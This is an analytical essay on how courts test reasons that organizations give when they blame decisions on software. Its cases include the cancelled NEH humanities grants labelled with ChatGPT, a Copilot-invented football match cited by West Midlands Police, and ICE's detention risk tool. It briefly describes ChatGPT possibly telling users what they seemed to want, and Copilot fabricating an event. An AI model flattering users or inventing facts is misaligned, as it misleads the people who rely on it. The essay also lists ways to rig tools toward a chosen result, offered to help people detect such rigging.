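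Comparators, people in a similar position whom the organization treated differently, are often the most persuasive proof. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), a company accused three workers of stealing antifreeze, fired the two white ones and kept the Black one. The Supreme Court let the white workers sue. At the 400-person firm, the obvious comparators would be the nine favorites whose scores were low enough for dismissal but who kept their jobs because the directors took them off the software's list. The dismissed staff may not be able to identify them without access to other people's scores. A Mexican American teacher lost in the Fifth Circuit because he hadn't shown that teachers of other races got better treatment. Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* reports that the Supreme Court left the decision alone.

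Suspicious timing can be evidence of retaliation. In *Mickey v. Zeidler Tool & Die Co.* (2008), an employer fired a man on the day it learned that he had filed a discrimination charge, and the Sixth Circuit held that timing that close could by itself support an inference of retaliation. But in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a gap of twenty months did not suggest retaliation, and that an employer may carry out a transfer it was considering before the employee sued. A change to a score's weights a week after the overtime complaints would therefore count against the directors, while a change the month before would mostly clear them of retaliating.

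Courts sometimes reject a stated reason because it is implausible. In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), a prosecutor said he had removed a Black student teacher from a jury because the man was worried about missing classes and might rush to a verdict. The Supreme Court did not believe him, because the man's dean had already said the absence would not be a problem and the prosecutor had accepted white jurors with more pressing commitments. As AI agents become more capable, implausibility is becoming a weaker argument against claims about what they did.

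Statistics can show that a stated reason doesn't fit the overall pattern of decisions. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company said it hired the best-qualified drivers. Eight of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, and the government also presented more than forty specific instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court found that the company had discriminated systematically. How much weight courts will give such statistics in future is unsettled. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Court will review the role of evidence of unequal effects in a dispute over school admissions, and that the ruling could affect employment cases.

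An employer that gives several reasons for a decision is harder to catch in a lie than one that gives a single reason. Bloomberg Law's *Miami-Dade Defeats Older White Employee's Biased Firing Lawsuit* (2025) describes a county official who lost because he did not refute enough of the county's reasons. A firm that cited a low score, a reorganization and a client complaint would be safer than one that cited only the score, even if the score was invented.

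### The prosecutors' file

*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) shows how several of these proofs can combine once an organization's internal papers become public. Timothy Foster, a Black teenager, stood trial in Georgia in 1987 for murdering an elderly white woman. Prosecutors removed all four Black people remaining in the jury pool, and the jury sentenced him to death. The Constitution forbids removing jurors because of race, and courts test the prosecutor's reasons in stages much like those in *McDonnell Douglas*. The prosecutors gave a long list of race-neutral reasons, and the Georgia courts accepted them.

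About twenty years later, Foster's lawyers used a state public-records law to get the prosecution's file. On copies of the jury list, somebody had highlighted the Black candidates' names in green. Other notes marked them "B#1", "B#2" and so on. A handwritten sheet headed "definite NO's" listed six names, and the first five were the Black candidates.

A prosecutor had said that the decision to remove Marilyn Garrett from the jury pool was made at the last minute, but her name was on the prosecution's sheet of definite refusals. He had also cited her divorce and her age, 34, although the prosecution had accepted divorced white jurors and younger white ones. Georgia's lawyers argued that the notes on race were preparation for defending against an accusation of bias. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the argument "reeks of afterthought", since nobody had made it before in nearly thirty years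 of litigation. The Supreme Court ruled for Foster by seven votes to one.

A list of names that predates the method that supposedly selected them would similarly undermine the 400-person firm's stated reason. Foster's lawyers took two decades to find their list, and they got it through a public-records law, a kind of law that does not apply to private companies.

### When a government agency gives the reason

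Courts hold government agencies to a different standard. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must explain its decisions, and a court can set aside a decision the agency has not properly explained. A challenger can therefore win by attacking the explanation, without proving discrimination or any other forbidden motive.

The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But internal records showed that Ross had started trying to add the question soon after taking office in early 2017, and nothing from that period suggested that he had voting rights in mind. His staff asked Homeland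 Security and the immigration-court office to request the question before the Justice Department agreed to do it. Commerce officials then helped prepare the Justice Department's request letter. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

The Supreme Court held that adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census would have been a reasonable choice on the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. But five justices sent the decision back because the only reason he gave "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote for them that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens. They did not identify the real reason and did not need to. The government then dropped the question.

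Roberts presented this as an unusual case. Officials are allowed to have unstated reasons, including political ones, and judges normally look beyond the record the agency supplies only after a strong showing of bad faith. Four justices dissented on this part. Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He worried that opponents of any policy would now look for hidden motives. His worry has some force, but the evidence in the census case was unusually strong, and most challengers will have less. Challengers to the later cancellation of federal humanities grants also used officials' own messages and testimony.

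Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have also judged an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, not on reasons it added later. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the government had ended a program that protected people brought to the country illegally as children, and a new secretary later added reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider them, though it said the department could make a new decision and give new reasons for it. Under this rule, an agency that told someone "the system found you ineligible" could not defend the decision in court as an official's careful judgment, or do the reverse.

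Courts apply a looser version of the same idea to private employers. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper learned after firing a 62-year-old woman that she had copied confidential documents, and argued that it would have fired her for that. The Court limited what she could recover but let her age discrimination claim go on, because "the employer could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". If the directors of the 400-person firm wrote their list a week before they ran the software, the scores can't have been their reason, however closely the two lists match.

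### Honest belief in a wrong score

The honest belief rule suits employers who say they relied on software. Under this rule, a reason is not a pretext if the decision-maker sincerely believed it, even if it was wrong. In *Kariotis v. Navistar International* (1997), a company fired a secretary on leave for knee surgery after investigators filmed her walking, driving and shopping. It concluded that she was faking, without having a doctor examine her. The Seventh Circuit held that her discrimination claims depended on whether the company honestly believed this, not on whether it was right.

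Asha, the employee whose weighted score came to 62, had an attendance figure of 40. Suppose that an import error had halved it and the true figure was 80. Her score should have been 70:

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 = 70

If the firm dismissed everyone who scored below 65, she lost her job because of a bug. The letter saying she performed badly is false. But the directors acted on the score, and if they trusted it, a court following *Kariotis* would not call their reason a pretext.

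The Sixth Circuit is stricter. In *Smith v. Chrysler Corp.* (1998), it required the employer to show that it reasonably relied on particular facts it had when it made the decision. A firm could argue that a score is such a fact, and the employee could answer that it isn't if the people who relied on it didn't know what went into it. The employee's reading seems better because the court was concerned with whether the employer had made a reasonably informed decision, but the case didn't involve software.

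Even the lenient version has limits. The employer has to have held the belief when it acted, so a score that arrives later doesn't help. Evidence that managers had heard about the attendance errors, or overrode the scores whenever they disliked them, would suggest that they didn't trust the system much. A manager who clicked "approve" forty times without looking would have trouble testifying to an honest belief about each employee, because that means claiming to have considered each one, which the system's timing data may contradict. The defense also doesn't help against a disparate impact claim like the Meta workers'.

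### Bias fed in by somebody else

The opposite problem arises when the final decision-maker is innocent but someone lower in the organization is not. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, then eats them while the cat is left with a burned paw.

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. A vice president of personnel, who had no such hostility, looked at the report and his file and fired him. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable under the law that protects reservists. An employer is liable if a supervisor's act is motivated by unlawful bias, intended to cause dismissal or similar harm,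 and closely enough connected to that harm to be a proximate cause of it. An independent review by the final decision-maker doesn't automatically break that connection. The justices didn't decide whether an employer is liable when the biased person is a co-worker rather than a supervisor.

The reasoning in Staub's case can still apply when a scoring formula replaces the vice president. Suppose Asha's attendance figure is correct after all, and the cutoff for dismissal is 60. Her manager dislikes reservists, knows that the scores will decide the layoffs, and gives her a rating of 50 when she deserves 80. Her score falls from 62 to 53 and she loses her job. The manager had a forbidden motive and meant to get her dismissed, and she would have kept her job with an accurate rating. Causation is easier to prove here than in Staub's case because anyone with the data can recalculate her score with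 the correct rating, while nobody can rerun the vice president's thinking without the tainted report.

The cat's paw theory applied in *Staub* should also cover a system's settings, at least where a supervisor chooses them. A director who raises the weight on weekend availability in order to push reservists to the bottom has done what Staub's supervisors did, but to more people at once. If a junior analyst makes the change out of personal spite, the employee's claim is less certain, because *Staub* left open whether an employer is liable when a co-worker's bias influences a decision. A change made by an outside vendor's engineer is even further from the facts of that case.

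The cat's paw theory is difficult to extend to models because it requires intent. *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (Páez, 2021) cites the usual legal definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Managers who gave women poor ratings for ten years did not intend a layoff that nobody had planned, based on a model that nobody had built. If the firm later trains a model on those ratings, the bias affects the layoff list, but *Staub* probably doesn't apply.

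Páez goes further and doubts that employees can prove intentional discrimination by algorithm. An employer can hide a forbidden category behind a neutral one that tracks it and then deny knowing about the connection, and a deliberately skewed dataset looks the same as a carelessly assembled one. This is right about the finished model but seems too pessimistic about other evidence, because somebody asked for the change and the request may survive. Páez would prefer to treat the problem as negligence and make the employer show what precautions it took against bias, arguing that bias in hiring software is now foreseeable. Employees would then not have to prove a motive, but Páez concedes that this would require new legislation.

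Selmi, in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, replies to such worries that existing law is adequate. He points out that many algorithms aren't black boxes and that disparate impact claims can deal with those that are. But employees seldom win those claims. Páez cites success rates of 19.2% in appeals courts and 25.1% in trial courts in selected years between 1983 and 2002, using figures from an earlier article by Selmi himself. These figures predate modern hiring software, so they don't settle the matter. Disparate impact claims also wouldn't help an employee whom the directors singled out personally.

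### When the real reason is legal

The largest gap in these tests is that a false reason is usually unlawful only if some rule makes the true reason matter. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason that a law or contract doesn't forbid. Personal dislike is generally allowed, as in Hicks's case.

The Fifth Circuit decided *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (2026) on the same point. Christian Brothers, a chain of car-repair shops, grants franchises only to Christians. It ended Evan Domanic's application and told him the reason was that he is Jewish. Domanic, who is Jewish by ethnicity and religion, sued under Section 1981, a civil rights statute that covers racial discrimination in contracts but not religious discrimination. The judges held that he had no claim under the statute because the evidence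 was that the company had excluded him for his religion. They added that the case would have gone to a jury if he had any evidence that the policy was a cover for ethnic discrimination, but he had none, and at least two of the company's franchisees were ethnic Jews.

If the directors of the 400-person firm picked forty people they found annoying and blamed the software, the letter would be a false attribution. The forty could prove that and still lose a pretext case. If the directors picked people who had complained about unpaid overtime, proving the same falsehood could win the case, because federal wage law forbids that kind of retaliation. An employee whose union contract requires good cause for dismissal would have a stronger case either way, since the employer would have to defend its actual reason. Other employees would need a law that requires the employer to give a true explanation.

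## Emails, drafts and testimony: the cancelled US humanities grants

Over three days in April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds historical research, archives and museum projects. The grants were worth over $100 million. The cancellation letter, sent under the name of the agency's acting chair, said that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and did not mention artificial intelligence. Federal agencies, unlike most private employers, have to explain their decisions in court, and in May several groups of American scholars and writers sued to get an explanation. A year later, the trial judge, Colleen McMahon, found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the acting chair had not made the decisions and that many of the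 reasons listed internally for the cancellations came from ChatGPT.

### How officials picked the grants

NEH normally awards a grant only after outside experts, its own staff and a council of private citizens have reviewed the application, and it almost never cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations. In the examples he gave, the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

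In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work connected with "gender ideology" or with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have tended to shut out. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as having a high, medium or low connection to these subjects. They marked 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning they saw no connection.

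The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that Trump had set up to cut spending, assigned Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or the humanities. Before they first met the NEH's leaders on March 12, Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", which he called "Detection Codes". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and put a virtual-reality visit to Mesa Verde National Park narrated by Native Americans among the craziest. Fox admitted that the labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. His search terms included no counterparts such as "white" or "heterosexual", according to the *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), filed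 by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued.

On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million unspent, which Cavanaugh wrote could "presumably be clawed back". Wolfson sent the staff ratings the next day.

Fox then went back to the 1,162 grants the staff had cleared. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually, in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The prompt also told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Such wording would hardly matter if he only wanted to sort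 the grants, so Fox was probably already planning to show the answers to other people.

ChatGPT marked many grants "Yes" that few people would connect with DEI. It gave a "Yes" to a grant for digitizing recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. Others were for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments.

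Fox combined the ChatGPT answers with the staff ratings, counting every grant the staff had flagged as a "Yes". The resulting spreadsheet listed 1,057 DEI grants, each with a "DEI Rationale" that was either a note that NEH had identified the connection or ChatGPT's sentence, copied word for word. Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed roughly 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. American Council of Learned Societies says the two men presumed these grants wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities.

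McDonald objected on April 1. He did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales, but he saw that some identified no connection to DEI, and he wrote that those grants should continue. In the same email he conceded, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his objection. Fox sent the cancellation notices from an email account outside the agency's usual system and typed in McDonald's signature. About 40 grants remained, many of them for editing the papers of men such as George Washington and Albert Einstein.

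### Getting the documents

The scholars knew very little of this when they sued. In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations because they probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But she did not think the scholars had yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. She ruled for them on that claim in May 2026, when she had the full record.

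The government had at first given the court 27 documents, all from NEH, and presented them as the complete record. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the companion suit, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, puts the number at 23.) None of the documents showed what criteria officials had used or who had applied them, and none mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. Even an honest search might have missed ChatGPT if it covered only NEH's files, since nobody at the agency knew that Fox had used it.

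In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce material from everyone who took part in the decisions, including DOGE, and to make the officials available for questioning under oath. She later compared the case to *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case, in which the official record had also left out how the decision was really made. About 3,700 more documents followed in January, but the government held back 96 of them as confidential legal communications. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, McMahon ordered their release in February, partly because many were messages between officials who weren't lawyers. She concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the first batch as complete.

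The scholars needed both the documents and the testimony to correct errors in each. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but his own email of April 1 contradicted him, and he couldn't tell lawyers why some grants had survived while similar ones had not. At the time, other staff had written to grantees that DOGE had cancelled their awards, and one added that "this was not an agency decision". These messages are good evidence because the staff were apologizing to disappointed scholars, not trying to win a lawsuit.

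In another instance, testimony corrected a misleading email. On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Anyone with only the email would reasonably have concluded that the White House was behind the rush. Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

Some evidence was lost because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The learned societies asked McMahon to penalize the government for the loss, including by drawing an adverse inference, a court's conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Under the federal rules, a judge can draw one from lost electronic messages only if the party meant to keep them from its opponent, and carelessness is not enough. McMahon criticized the officials' record-keeping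 but found no such intent. She also found that the loss had not harmed the scholars, since they had won without the messages. A claimant with weaker evidence might not win without them, and would still have to prove why an official chose an app that deletes messages.

### "The devil made me do it"

The Constitution generally bars the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint, and from sorting people by race or religion without an exceptionally strong justification. The scholars argued that the DEI labels did both. According to McMahon, the government suggested in reply that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. But in the passages she quotes from its brief, the government made the milder claim that Fox "only used ChatGPT" to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI and to "inform" the rationales. Elsewhere the government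 acknowledged that it had ended grants because of their perceived connection to DEI. It was therefore using the software to put some distance between its officials and the individual labels, without claiming that software had cancelled the grants.

McMahon rejected this argument. It reminded her of the comedian Flip Wilson, whose character Geraldine Jones excused her behavior by saying, "The devil made me do it." DOGE's staff had picked the tool, written the question, decided that a connection to DEI was grounds for cancellation, and then used the answers. She added that lawyers whose briefs cite cases invented by AI could make the same excuse, and that courts punish them anyway.

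She also relied on what Fox did after he got the answers. He described them as an "intermediary step", which implies that somebody reviewed them afterward. But neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had read a ChatGPT rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. This would show little for a handful of grants, but ChatGPT had labeled hundreds, including one to a museum of decorative metalwork, and anybody checking them seriously would have rejected some of the labels. The lack of even one rejection is hard to explain unless nobody was checking, or the officials meant to cancel the grants regardless of the answers.

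Under questioning, Fox defended ChatGPT's DEI labels. He agreed with the label on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War, because the film was "focused on a singular race". He said much the same about a film on Jewish women whom the Nazis had forced into slave labor. McMahon took these answers as proof that DOGE shared ChatGPT's classifications. They are weaker evidence of what Fox was thinking in March 2025, because a person defending a list months later may give reasons he never considered while making it. They do show that the standard he endorsed was at least as broad as ChatGPT's.

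McMahon returned to the subject in her analysis of racial and religious discrimination, writing, "The Government cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT." Fox had pasted the rationales into the lists he used to choose grants and had done nothing to keep ChatGPT from judging grants by race. She refused to treat the output as the act of an independent party coming between the officials and the harm, reasoning that once officials adopt AI-generated classifications in an official decision, the classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes.

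Her best illustration is a pair of projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and "No" for a reading program that included veterans in West Texas. Employment lawyers look for comparators like these, and the clearest difference between the two is ethnicity. The comparison was easy here because both answers were in the same spreadsheet.

### What ChatGPT changed

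None of this means that ChatGPT was irrelevant. The figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The staff cleared 1,162 grants, and about 400 of those that Fox and Cavanaugh reviewed had no flag from either the staff or ChatGPT. If those 400 were all among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the rest:

1,162 − 400 ≈ 760

The DEI spreadsheet had 1,057 entries, so the staff must have flagged about 300 of them. About half of the roughly 1,480 grants on the cancellation lists therefore had a reason written by ChatGPT. A fifth were listed because of a staff rating, and most of the others because they dated from the Biden years and the two men saw no reason to keep them.

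Cavanaugh testified that no DEI grant could go on the "keep" list, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT meant cancellation. But most grants that got a "No" were cancelled too. Only about 40 grants survived, or roughly one in ten of the 400 without a flag. If the 760 flagged grants had faced the same odds without ChatGPT, about 75 of them would have survived. For the other 685 or so, ChatGPT supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. This crude calculation assumes that officials would have treated all the cleared grants alike, but Wolfson recalled that DOGE's aims widened over time from DEI to anything that didn't fit the new priorities.

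The case therefore combines several of the arrangements that an outsider might suspect. People chose the main criteria, DEI and the Biden years, before ChatGPT was involved, so the decision was not genuinely automated. But nobody at DOGE seems to have examined the individual labels, so the human review of them was nominal. The absurd rationales support this reading, because someone looking for an excuse to cancel the Boston Pops grant would probably have written a better one.

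There is also some evidence of masking. Fox ran ChatGPT only on grants that the staff had cleared, so it could add grants to the DEI list but not remove any. He testified that he was looking for additional grants to end. The phrase "relate at all" encouraged a "Yes" for even the slightest connection. But ChatGPT answered "No" about a third of the time, and Fox kept those answers in his spreadsheet. If he had wanted to rig the outcome, he could have rephrased the question until the remaining 400 answers became "Yes", but there is no sign that he tried.

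McMahon suggests another explanation for the strange answers, which is that ChatGPT may have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Chatbots do tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but the prompt didn't mention cancelling anything, and the many "No" answers don't fit this theory well. The question's vague wording would explain most of what she describes. Asking it again with a proper definition of DEI could test this.

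The judge didn't need to decide how much ChatGPT had contributed and how much the men using it had. In allowing the grantees to sue as a group, she wrote that the important point was that someone had attached the label, whether "DOGE, ChatGPT, or DOGE using ChatGPT". Her finding that DOGE had no authority to cancel grants didn't depend on ChatGPT's role either, because Congress had given the power over NEH's money to its chair. She called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". The explanation grantees received in April 2025 falsely attributed the cancellations to a person who had objected to many of them. ChatGPT was offered as an explanation only after the lawsuit had exposed its use.

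### The appeal

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on July 6, 2026. On August 5, McMahon ordered it to set aside 2.5% of the grant money in case the scholars' lawyers are later entitled to a share. The lawyers had asked for 15%. The litigation was ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

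The government's best chance on appeal may be its argument that a dispute over cancelled grants is really a contract claim, which belongs in a specialized court. It relies on two emergency orders that the Supreme Court issued in 2025. McMahon read those orders narrowly. If the appeals court reads them more broadly, it could throw out her judgment without questioning her account of how officials chose the grants. The scholarly societies have their own appeal over NEH's closed offices and programs, which McMahon removed from the case early on. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave May 29 as the date for oral argument.

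### The football match that never happened

A British case from the same period also involved an AI error that was easy to spot when checked. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's written case for the ban mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

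The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament that his force did not use AI and that the mistake came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he apologized and acknowledged that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. His first answer had presented a machine's error as a human one, the reverse of the usual excuse, though he said he had believed it at the time.

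Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the affair for the government that month and did not blame Copilot for the ban. He found that confirmation bias had led the force to look for evidence supporting a ban it already favored. The force had overstated the threat from the Israeli supporters and understated the danger to them. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies in its case, so correcting that error alone would have left the case slanted.

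In both cases, people leaned toward a result and then used a chatbot while building the argument for it. Copilot probably affected the outcome less, because it contributed one false item to a longer argument, whereas ChatGPT labeled hundreds of grants. Both cases show that a mistake typical of AI is good evidence that somebody used AI, but poor evidence that the AI made the decision. In Birmingham, an inspector had to look at how the police had gathered everything else before anyone could tell whether AI had made the decision.

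### The school in Minab

There is much less evidence about AI's part in a far graver case, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The American military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, and hit more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

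Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

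Everybody quoted so far has an interest in the answer. Officials who blame the software may be protecting the people who approved the target, and the companies have products to defend. The explanations also point to different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, officers working only with paper maps could have made the same mistake. If people ignored a warning, the failure was theirs, whatever the software had recommended. Blaming reliance on AI requires more specific proof, such as that reviewers had reason to doubt a recommendation but approved it because it came from the system, or that they had too little time to check it.

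The humanities grants case was in a similar position when the court had only the first 27 documents, but the missing files were mostly emails and spreadsheets that a judge could order the government to hand over. For Minab, the useful records would include the date of the imagery, any warnings that analysts sent, and how much time the approving officer had to look at the target. The military holds these records and can classify them.

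## Settings and change records: tools adjusted to give a chosen answer

Software often keeps a history of its settings. When someone adjusts a tool to get a particular answer, that history may include the old settings, the new ones and the date of the change. These records can expose masking even without an incriminating email.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) warns that data mining, which trains software on past records to predict things about people, can be used to mask deliberate discrimination. Such software can disadvantage a group by accident if its designers pick a poor target to predict, train it on skewed records, or use inputs that happen to track race or sex. A prejudiced employer can do any of these things on purpose, and the finished tool will look just like one that discriminates by accident. Barocas and Selbst expected this to be uncommon, because discrimination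 is already so hard to prove that an employer has little reason to go to the trouble of an elaborate disguise. That was a fair judgment in 2016, but it is weaker now that language models have made the disguise easy to produce. The same methods also work for any other result that people have chosen in advance.

### Seven ways to dismiss Asha

Suppose the directors of the 400-person firm want to dismiss Asha, who has poor attendance and a weighted score of 62. They can do it without changing her record.

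- They could change what the model predicts. A model trained to predict absences would probably rank her near the bottom, while one trained to predict sales might not. As Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out, accuracy is always relative to the output someone has chosen, so the directors could truthfully call either model accurate.
- They could change the inputs. Fagan (2025) imagines a promotion tool that ignores sex but marks down employees who take more paternity leave, and a lending tool that ignores race but uses the applicant's high school.
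- Swapping the weights on sales and attendance would lower her score to 56.
- Raising the cutoff from 60 to 65 would dismiss her on her existing score.
- With a language model, they could word the prompt so that it leans toward the answer they want, as Justin Fox did when he asked ChatGPT whether a grant related "at all" to DEI.
- They could try products from three vendors and buy the one that ranks her lowest.
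- They could rerun a language model until her name came up. If she appears on one list in ten, the chance that she appears at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In twenty tries it is 88%.

Anyone who compares versions of a tool can find a change to its target, inputs, weights or cutoff. Shopping among vendors or rerunning a model to get the chosen answer leaves the tool itself unchanged, so an auditor who examined only the final version would find no fault with it. The auditor would need the trial accounts, the prompt history or the discarded lists.

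### The immigration agency's risk tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it believes it can deport and decides whether to hold them while their cases proceed. The law requires it to hold some of them, but officers must consider the rest individually. They can release someone who is neither dangerous nor likely to flee, sometimes on a bond, which the person loses if they fail to appear.

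Since early 2013 officers across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed its scoring from government records. The program adds up separate points for danger to the public, based mostly on criminal history, and for flight risk. It rates each as low, medium or high and looks up the combination in a grid. At first the grid had four answers: release, detain with the option of bond, detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor could override a recommendation but had to write down why.

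Supervisors overrode the tool about a quarter of the time in the first months, most often to deny bond. In January 2014 headquarters changed the scoring and told field offices that this would align the tool with "the actual Detain/Release decisions" officers were making, and that supervisors would need to override it less.

For example, headquarters raised a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana from 2 points to 4, and lowered the top of the low-danger range from 4 points to 3. Either change alone would have left a person with only that conviction in the low range. Together they made the person a medium danger, for whom the tool no longer recommended release. It usually left the decision to the supervisor, who could now detain the person without recording an override or giving a reason.

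Some of the 2014 changes made the scoring more lenient, such as giving less weight to petty theft and more to family ties. But Evans and Koulish found that headquarters had justified the stricter scoring by what supervisors were already doing, not by evidence that people rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. They asked for data behind the choice of factors and received none. Because headquarters had fitted the tool to the habits it was meant to constrain, later agreement between the officers and the tool is poor evidence that either was right.

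The next major revision, in February 2015, followed the Obama administration's priorities for deportation. The tool stopped recommending bond for anyone. Entering the country without authorization after January 1, 2014, now added 14 flight-risk points, and 9 were enough for a high rating. Community ties could subtract at most 6, so a recent entrant with every possible tie still had 8 points and a medium rating. Other signs that someone might abscond, such as having fled before, no longer counted.

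In mid-2017, under President Trump, ICE changed its risk assessment program so that it could no longer recommend release, even for a person it rated low on both danger and flight risk. An officer who wanted to release that person had to go against the program's recommendation or act without one.

### What the New York records showed

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), a legal advocacy group, asked ICE for records about the tool in July 2018. ICE refused, and the group had to sue to get them, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. It then used the records in a second lawsuit, filed in February 2020 with the Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had jailed.

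David Hausman, then a doctoral student in political science, analyzed the data for the court. These are his figures for people whom the tool itself rated low on both danger and flight risk, as Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, another name for the same case, reports them:

| New York office's decision | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
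| Bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detain without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

Among everyone the office arrested, whatever their risk, the share who got release or bond fell from about 29% to under 2%.

ICE told the court that the decision was "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel", who considered each person individually, and did not blame the software. It also denied having any policy against release. A deputy director of the New York office said that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in fiscal 2019 involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that this could explain a sudden drop in 2017 only if the people ICE arrested had suddenly changed, and ICE did not argue that they had. The record showed that it was arresting more people without criminal backgrounds. He concluded that the agency could not credibly dispute "that which its own data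 strongly shows".

The tool may have caused only part of the drop. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, cites an estimate that removing the release option halved releases. If that had been the whole effect in New York, about 23% of low-risk people would still have been released or granted bond, but fewer than 4% were. This suggests that New York officials were also following a stricter practice of their own, though the calculation is rough because the estimate may not apply to this office or this group. Either way, ICE's account was misleading because it described individual judgment when the outcomes hardly varied between individuals.

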